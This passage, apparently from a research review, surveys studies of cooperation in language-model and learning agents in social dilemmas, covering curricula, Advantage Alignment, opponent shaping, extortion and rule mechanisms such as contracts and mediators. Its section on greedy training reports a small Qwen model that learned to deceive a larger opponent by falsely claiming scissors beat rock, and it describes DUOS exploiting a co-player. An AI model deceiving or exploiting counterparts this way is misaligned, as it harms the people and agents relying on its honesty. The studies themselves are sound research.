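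This transfer occurred only when the training used repeated public goods games and the difficulty of the games matched the model's ability. Two-player games of reciprocity did not produce it.

The failure of two-player games fits the experiments with Gemma, where a model could earn full reward by linking its co-player's last move to one of two words. That link is useless in an environment with neither the words nor an obvious last move. In a public goods game, a player has to choose an amount, and the choice affects several people at once. Harm in ordinary tasks is often like this, since it may fall on people who have done nothing to the agent and will never be able to retaliate. This may be why the public goods game taught something more general, but that is a guess.

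Matching a game's difficulty to a model's ability also makes sense because the model learns by trial and error. A small model's rewards are mostly noise when the game is too hard, while a larger model may immediately find a shortcut in a game that is too easy and learn nothing else. A negative result with one model and one game is therefore weak evidence about moral fine-tuning in general.

A fall in harmful actions is evidence of a moral disposition only if the agent still does its job, because an agent can also cause less harm by doing less overall. The most informative comparison would again be with a model trained to maximize its own payoff in the same games.

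### A curriculum that lowered payoffs

*Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (Madmoun and Lahlou, 2025) found that playing a series of games first can also lead to worse results. Groups of four language models played a ten-round public goods game in which players could pay to punish one another. Some groups first completed a curriculum of a two-player Prisoner's Dilemma, a four-player version, and a short public goods game without punishment. After each stage, Claude Opus 4.1 read the record of play and wrote strategic lessons for the next one.

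| Preparation | Average payoff in the final game |
|---|---|
| None | 211.7 |
| Short public goods game only | 199.0 |
| All three games, in random order | 182.0 |
| All three games, in order of difficulty | 153.6 |
| All three games in order, with neutral lessons | 251.1 |

The full curriculum lowered payoffs by 27.4 per cent. The smaller drop after a single preparatory game could be due to chance, given how much payoffs varied between groups.

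Madmoun and Lahlou added the curriculum's written lessons to the prompts without changing the models' weights, and they leave fine-tuning to future work. They also used no moral reward. Because their study did not test moral fine-tuning, the drop in payoffs is not evidence against the results of Tennant and colleagues or *Pedagogical Games*.

Madmoun and Lahlou show how a bad lesson can spread from one game to another. Their curriculum opened with three-round Prisoner's Dilemmas, where defecting is the self-interested choice, and the lessons included this point. Many agents then applied this advice in a longer game with punishment, where cooperation had a better chance. One decided to defect from the first round because the lessons had led it to expect mutual defection. Madmoun and Lahlou call this learned pessimism and found it in 62 per cent of the reasoning they examined from the full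 curriculum. When they replaced the lessons with neutral advice, such as to consider the options carefully, the figure fell below 5 per cent.

The neutral groups also earned more than groups with no preparation, although neutral advice contains nothing learned from the earlier games. This suggests that a line or two in the prompt can shift payoffs considerably, even without strategic content.

Payoffs in this game are also a poor measure of cooperation, because punishment lowers the payoffs of both the punisher and the target. When Madmoun and Lahlou let players send one word to each other before choosing, contributions rose from 48 to 71 per cent, but average payoffs fell from 184.4 to 127.5. The full-curriculum and neutral groups both had a reported cooperation rate of zero, but their payoffs differed by almost 100. The curriculum may therefore have lowered payoffs partly by increasing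 punishment rather than by reducing cooperation.

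## Cooperation learned from individual reward: a comparison

Moral fine-tuning, team rewards and stakes in a co-player's return all make a model value something besides its own payoff. Researchers with a rival approach leave each agent with its own reward and expect cooperation to come from agents that foresee how others will respond to them, or from rules that put cooperation in each agent's interest. Tewolde argues in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that whoever runs a platform where AI agents trade and negotiate may have little control over the agents' goals. Some developers will not train their agents to be moral, and moral training may not survive pressure to earn more. A cooperative reward adds little if self-interest can produce the same behaviour.

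### Ordinary training makes language models greedy

Small networks that learn a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma from their own reward tend to end up always defecting. Language models might not, because they start with cooperative habits learned from people. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) tested this in three two-player games of ten rounds each.

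The first environment is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. The game's name does not appear in the prompt, which labels the actions A and B. In Split No-Comm, the agents divide hats, books and balls, each worth 1 or 10 points to an agent. Both agents see all the values, and each claims a number of every item. If the claims exceed the supply, the agents split the items in proportion to their claims.

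In Trust-and-Split, two agents divide ten coins. Each privately draws rock, paper or scissors, and a coin is worth 10 points to the agent with the winning hand and 1 to the other. Each agent sends one message before they claim coins, and they see each other's hands afterwards. If both always claim all ten coins, each gets five, worth 50 points with the winning hand and 5 with the losing hand, or 27.5 on average. If the agent with the winning hand always takes all ten, each averages 50.

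Piche and colleagues trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models to maximize their individual rewards, with copies of themselves as partners. Every model ended at the greedy level in every game, although all had started above it in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In Trust-and-Split, the trained agents told the truth about their hands and then claimed all the coins.

A small Qwen model learned to deceive its opponent when it was rewarded only for its own points. It trained against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model that was not learning, and sometimes insisted that scissors beat rock and that it therefore deserved the coins. The larger model accepted this, and its reward fell as the small model's rose. A single run against GPT-5 nano had a similar result. Both opponents are 2025 models set to low reasoning effort, so current frontier models might not believe the false claim.

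### How Advantage Alignment works

Ordinary reinforcement learning treats a co-player as part of the environment. In opponent shaping, an agent also accounts for how its actions will change the co-player's behaviour. LOLA introduced this idea. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts that independent learners kept defecting in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, and that LOLA's researchers were surprised when their agents rediscovered tit-for-tat. But LOLA was unstable in the hidden-gift task, and it is impractical for language models because the computation it needs grows with the square of the number of parameters.

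Advantage Alignment makes a much cheaper change to ordinary training. Piche and colleagues' version has four steps:

1. The agents play a group of games that all start from the same random draws, such as the same hands.
2. For each turn, training calculates each agent's advantage, which is its return from that turn onwards minus the average in the other games of the group.
3. It adds up the agent's own advantages from earlier turns, with less weight on older ones.
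4. It multiplies that sum by the co-player's current advantage and adds the result to the agent's own current advantage.

The total replaces the usual advantage in the policy gradient:

$$A_t^{*}=A_t^1+\beta\gamma\,A_t^2\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{\,t-k}A_k^1$$

Here A¹ is the agent's advantage, A² is the co-player's, γ is the discount factor and β sets the strength of the added term. Suppose β = 1, γ = 0.9 and there has been one earlier turn, in which the agent's advantage was either +2 or −2. Suppose cooperating now has an advantage of −1 for the agent and +2 for its co-player, and defecting has the same advantages with the signs reversed.

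| | After a good turn (+2) | After a bad turn (−2) |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2.24 | −4.24 |
| **Defect** | −2.24 | 4.24 |

With the added term, training favours cooperating when things have gone well and defecting when they have gone badly. The values would otherwise be −1 for cooperating and 1 for defecting in both columns, so training would favour defection.

The method's derivation assumes that the co-player tends to choose actions with higher expected returns, so an agent can influence the co-player by changing those returns. *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (2024) shows that LOLA relies on a similar product of advantages. It also proves that the added term preserves Nash equilibria. This does not guarantee cooperation, because two players who always defect are also in equilibrium.

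This is only partly learning from individual reward. Calculating A² during training requires the co-player's rewards, although the trained agent does not need them. The factor that multiplies A² also works like the weight in reward sharing, except that it rises when the agent has been doing well and turns negative when it has been doing badly. The factor applies even in the last round, when the agent has no future behaviour left to influence.

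*Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives a version for larger groups that adds one such term for each co-player. The sum of past advantages is the same in every term, so an agent harmed by one free-rider also has less incentive to help everyone else.

### Results in the three dilemmas

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Qwen2.5-7B agents trained with Advantage Alignment cooperated with copies of themselves and with a program that always cooperates. Against a program that always defects, they lost the first round and then defected. The table gives average points per round in the other two games, with the first-named agent's score first.

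| Pairing | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|
| Two greedy agents | 82.5 each | 27.5 each |
| Two cooperators | 127.5 each | 49.9 each |
| Cooperator and greedy agent | 68.3 and 141.7 | 17.5 and 50.6 |
| Two Advantage Alignment agents | 109.8 each | 41.6 each |
| Advantage Alignment agent and cooperator | 134 and 102.7 | 44.9 and 37.1 |
| Advantage Alignment agent and greedy agent | 82.0 and 86.5 | 26.2 and 30.0 |

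In Split No-Comm, the cooperators and greedy agents follow fixed rules, and the rules allow each of two players to average at most 127.5. In Trust-and-Split, the cooperators learned from the sum of both players' rewards and the greedy agents from their own. This is the most direct comparison available between a collective reward and opponent shaping, because the starting model and the game are the same. The collective reward worked better among cooperators and much worse against greedy agents.

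The cooperators' 17.5 is surprisingly low. An agent that claims all the coins when it has the better hand and none when it has the worse one would average 25 against an opponent that always claims everything. The trained cooperators must therefore have given away coins even when they had the better hand, perhaps because of what the greedy agents told them.

Piche and colleagues also trained new agents to maximize their own reward against each frozen Advantage Alignment agent. The new agents could not exploit the frozen ones and ended up cooperating. This is stronger evidence than a good score against a fixed defector, since a learner can search for weaknesses.

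The method is less reliable than these averages suggest. Two of eight training runs ended in greedy play, and all three runs with another model, Olmo3 7B, broke down into malformed output. If β is too large, agents can raise the added term by lowering their own returns, since the product of two negative advantages is positive. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) left the original small-network version out of a tournament because it failed the paper's reproduction check. Piche and colleagues tested new co-players but no new games, so it is unknown whether the learned reciprocity would carry over to another dilemma.

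### Learning to recognise and shape a co-player

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, obtained cooperation without an added reward term. They trained sequence models, which base each action on the episode so far, to maximise their own return in a 100-round Prisoner's Dilemma. Each agent played half its episodes with another learning agent and half with a randomly chosen simple program. Each program had five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. An agent had to work out from its co-player's moves what kind of co-player it had.

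Agents trained this way learned to cooperate with one another. When Weis and colleagues removed the simple programs, or told each agent who its co-player was, the agents learned to defect. To find out why, the researchers trained agents in stages.

An agent trained only against simple programs learned to identify each one's strategy and switch to the best reply within the episode. The researchers then froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned extortion, which means making cooperation just attractive enough for the other player while keeping most of the gain. For example, with the payoffs of Piche and colleagues' Prisoner's Dilemma, an extortioner could always defect after the other player defects and cooperate half the time after the other player cooperates. The other player then averages about 1.5 by always cooperating and 1 by always defecting. A player that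 adapts will therefore cooperate, giving the extortioner an average of 4.

Finally, the researchers trained two extortioners together. Each pushed the other to cooperate more within an episode, and further training reinforced the change until both cooperated. This explains why telling agents who their co-player was undermined cooperation. An agent that already knows whom it faces does not need to learn to adapt during the episode, so its co-player has no adaptation to shape.

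Baker's random stakes also produced reciprocity in agents that were unsure about their co-players. But varied co-players alone may not be enough. Piche and colleagues had their language models play against stored earlier versions of themselves, and the models still became greedy without the Advantage Alignment term, possibly because earlier versions of one agent are too similar. Weis and colleagues suggest that foundation models, which already adapt to what is in their prompts, could learn to cooperate by training with varied co-players, but their evidence comes from small networks in one two-player game.

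### When shaping ends in exploitation

An agent that can shape its co-player does not necessarily cooperate with it. Lee and colleagues trained DUOS, a learned rule that changes an agent's policy after each match. The agent trained with ordinary learners, near-constant cooperators and defectors, and copies of itself. Training rewarded it for its own return over a long series of matches, except when it played a copy. In that case, both copies received the average of their returns, which is a team reward.

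In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, DUOS agents cooperated in 99.8 per cent of the final rounds with copies of themselves, with which they had shared a reward in training. DUOS exploited a simpler, ordinary learner whose return had not counted towards its reward. By the end, DUOS cooperated with this learner in 16.4 per cent of rounds, while the learner cooperated in 92.9 per cent. When the researchers replayed the matches with DUOS using its final policy from the start, the learner cooperated in only 14.1 per cent of rounds, so its earlier cooperation depended on how DUOS's behaviour changed from match to match.

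Lee and colleagues then used the same rule in two new games without retraining. It placed third of seven in Chicken and fifth of seven in Stag Hunt. In Stag Hunt it outscored every opponent head to head, which a player can do only by hunting hare while the other hunts stag. It therefore gave up the higher payoff both players could have had by hunting stag together.

### Seeing the game from the other side

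Advantage Alignment needs the co-player's rewards during training. Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, avoid this by having an agent estimate what it would gain in its co-player's place. The agent learns Q_i, the return it expects from each pair of actions, and a model that predicts how the co-player will respond to its own action. Its cooperative policy then maximises

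$$Q_i^C=Q_i(s,a_i,a_j)+\alpha\,Q_i(s,\hat a_j,a_i)$$

where â_j is the predicted response. In the second term the two players have swapped places. Take one round of a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 3, 0, 4 and 1, and let α = 1. If the agent expects its co-player to cooperate, cooperating is worth 3 + 3 = 6 and defecting 4 + 0 = 4. If it expects defection, cooperating is worth 0 + 4 = 4 and defecting 1 + 1 = 2. These are the joint payoffs. The agent never sees the co-player's reward, but it reconstructs a group reward by assuming that the co-player wants what it would want itself. The assumption held up in tests with unequal payoffs, but it would fail with somebody like the cook who prefers the slower tomato soup.

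The example also shows this policy's weakness, which is that it cooperates with defectors. Against an agent trained with PPO on its own reward, the cooperative version averaged 0.7 points in the Prisoner's Dilemma, while its co-player averaged 3.7. Morri and colleagues therefore train a second, hostile policy that subtracts the last term instead of adding it, so the agent gains by lowering its co-player's expected return. A running total records how much worse the co-player's moves are for the agent than cooperative moves would be. When the total passes a threshold, the agent switches to the hostile policy for a fixed number of steps, then tries cooperating again.

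With this switch, the agent led its PPO co-player to cooperate while both were still learning. Their joint payoff in the Prisoner's Dilemma was 5.99 out of 6, compared with 2 for a pair of PPO agents. In the Traveler's Dilemma, where each player gains by naming a slightly lower number than the other, the joint payoff rose less, from 14 to 16.8 out of 20.

Retaliation was less useful in CleanUp-Lite, a small two-player version of Cleanup. The joint reward was 14 for two PPO agents, 16 for a PPO agent and the switching agent, and 18 for a PPO agent and the unconditional cooperator. The results varied enough between runs that this order could be due to chance. The switching agent tried to zap its co-player about twice as often as the unconditional cooperator did, and a zapped agent cannot clean for five rounds.

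In self-play, agents with only the cooperative policy also outperformed QMIX in all three matrix games, although QMIX optimises the group's total reward. Training on a collective reward therefore does not always produce the best result for the group, even among familiar partners.

### Reasoning models that free-ride

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that better reasoning went with less cooperation in several models, the opposite of what we would expect if foresight made agents cooperate. Seven copies of a language model played 15 rounds of a public goods game. Each agent received 20 tokens per round, and contributions were multiplied by 1.6. In every round, each agent first chose between a group whose members could pay to reward or punish one another and a group without sanctions. The prompt gave the agents no goal. The researchers counted an agent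 as a free-rider in any round where it contributed 5 tokens or fewer.

| Model | Average contribution | Free-riding | Chose sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% | 99.6% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 97.5% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69.3% | 28.0% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51.4% | 47.6% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% | 100% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 29.5% | 70.5% |

The first two models do not use extended reasoning and the rest do. An o1-mini agent explained that contributing nothing would "maximize my own payoff". That is correct for a single round, but o1-mini agents earned less per round than Llama agents did (39.8 tokens compared with 46.8). The o1-mini agents saw the benefit of free-riding but did not find a way to stop everyone else from doing the same.

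One exception to this pattern was o3-mini at medium effort, which never free-rode and contributed about half its tokens whatever happened. The figures for o1-preview and high-effort o3-mini come from only one run each. Reasoning is probably not the only cause, because newer models defect without it.

### Changing the rules instead of the agents

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026) tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, on the Prisoner's Dilemma, a public goods game, the Traveler's Dilemma and a trust game. Payoffs were scaled so that 0 is the payoff when everybody defects and 1 is the payoff when everybody cooperates.

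In single games with no added rules, the average score was 0.07. The recent models nearly always defected, and only GPT-4o, an older model, cooperated about half the time in most games. The prompts told every model to maximise its own points, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma and the public goods game means defecting. The result therefore shows how models follow a selfish instruction, not how they would play without one.

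Tewolde and colleagues then added rules that leave the original choices open but can make cooperation worthwhile. They also simulated selection, in which models that earn more become more common.

| Added rule | Average score | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition with the same co-player | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| New co-players, with their recent records | 0.32 | – |
| New co-players, with their past partners' records too | 0.23 | – |
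| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Mediation lets a player hand its decision to a third party whose plan everyone knows in advance. In *CoopEval*'s Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. A mediator's plan could be to cooperate for both players if both delegate, and to defect for a player who delegates alone. Delegating is then never worse than playing for oneself, and a player who delegates gets 2 instead of 1 when the other player also delegates.

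A contract commits players to payments that depend on their actions. If anyone who defects against a cooperator must pay the cooperator 2 points, the defector ends up with 1 and the cooperator with 2. Cooperating is then better whatever the other player does. In the experiments, each agent proposed a mediator or contract, and the agents voted on which one to use.

Repetition works through the threat of losing future cooperation. If each round has a chance δ of being followed by another, a player facing somebody who will never forgive a defection does better to cooperate when

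$$\frac{2}{1-\delta}\ \ge\ 3+\frac{\delta}{1-\delta},\qquad\text{that is, when }\delta\ge\tfrac12$$

The experiments used δ = 0.8, well above that threshold. But when partners changed every round, the score fell by almost half, even though the agents could read each new partner's record. Adding information about the partner's past partners lowered the score further, although in theory it helps players tell a defection that punished a defector from one that exploited a cooperator.

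Some of the models' behaviour was hard to explain as strategy. When partners changed, models cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no record yet. They also cooperated more when further rounds were less likely, even though this weakens the threat of future punishment. Tewolde suggests that the agents may have struggled because they had no shared norm for judging one another's records.

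The near-perfect scores after selection also need careful interpretation, because selection changes which models make up the population and no model learned anything. The result does suggest that, under these rules, people who choose the agent that earns most would end up with cooperative agents. Without the rules, selection eliminated GPT-4o, the only model that often cooperated.

Contracts did not benefit every model equally. Before selection, Gemini without reasoning averaged 1.14, above the score for full cooperation, while Claude averaged 0.56 and GPT-4o 0.45. Contract payments can transfer points between agents as well as discourage defection. Contracts and mediators also need a platform that can enforce them, which a grid world provides automatically and an open market may not. The same rules can also support collusion, such as sellers agreeing to keep prices high.

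### Exploitable cooperators and conditional ones

The Trust-and-Split scores allow a rough estimate of when unconditional cooperation does better. If agents meet only their own kind and greedy agents, those trained on summed rewards score higher on average than Advantage Alignment agents as long as fewer than about half of their encounters are with greedy agents.

That favours the collective reward only while the mix of agents stays fixed. A greedy agent among the summed-reward cooperators earns 50.6, slightly more than the 49.9 they earn with one another, so developers who copy the highest-earning agent have a reason to switch to a greedy one. Among Advantage Alignment agents, a greedy agent earns 30.0, less than the 41.6 they earn with one another.

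Strategic cooperators pose a different risk because they may stop cooperating when it no longer benefits them. The recent models in *CoopEval* cooperated under contracts and defected without them, and DUOS turned against a co-player that could not resist. Agents trained on a collective reward can also cooperate conditionally. In tests by Zarov and colleagues, cooperation did not improve uniformly and varied with incentives and enforcement.

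Piche and colleagues' Prisoner's Dilemma result fits this division least well. Against a program that always cooperates, the Advantage Alignment agents cooperated and earned 3 points a round, although defecting would have earned them 5. In the other two games, they took more than an equal share from unconditional cooperators but left those cooperators better off than two greedy agents would have been. The formula may explain this, because when the history is good, training rewards actions that help the co-player, even if the co-player would never retaliate.
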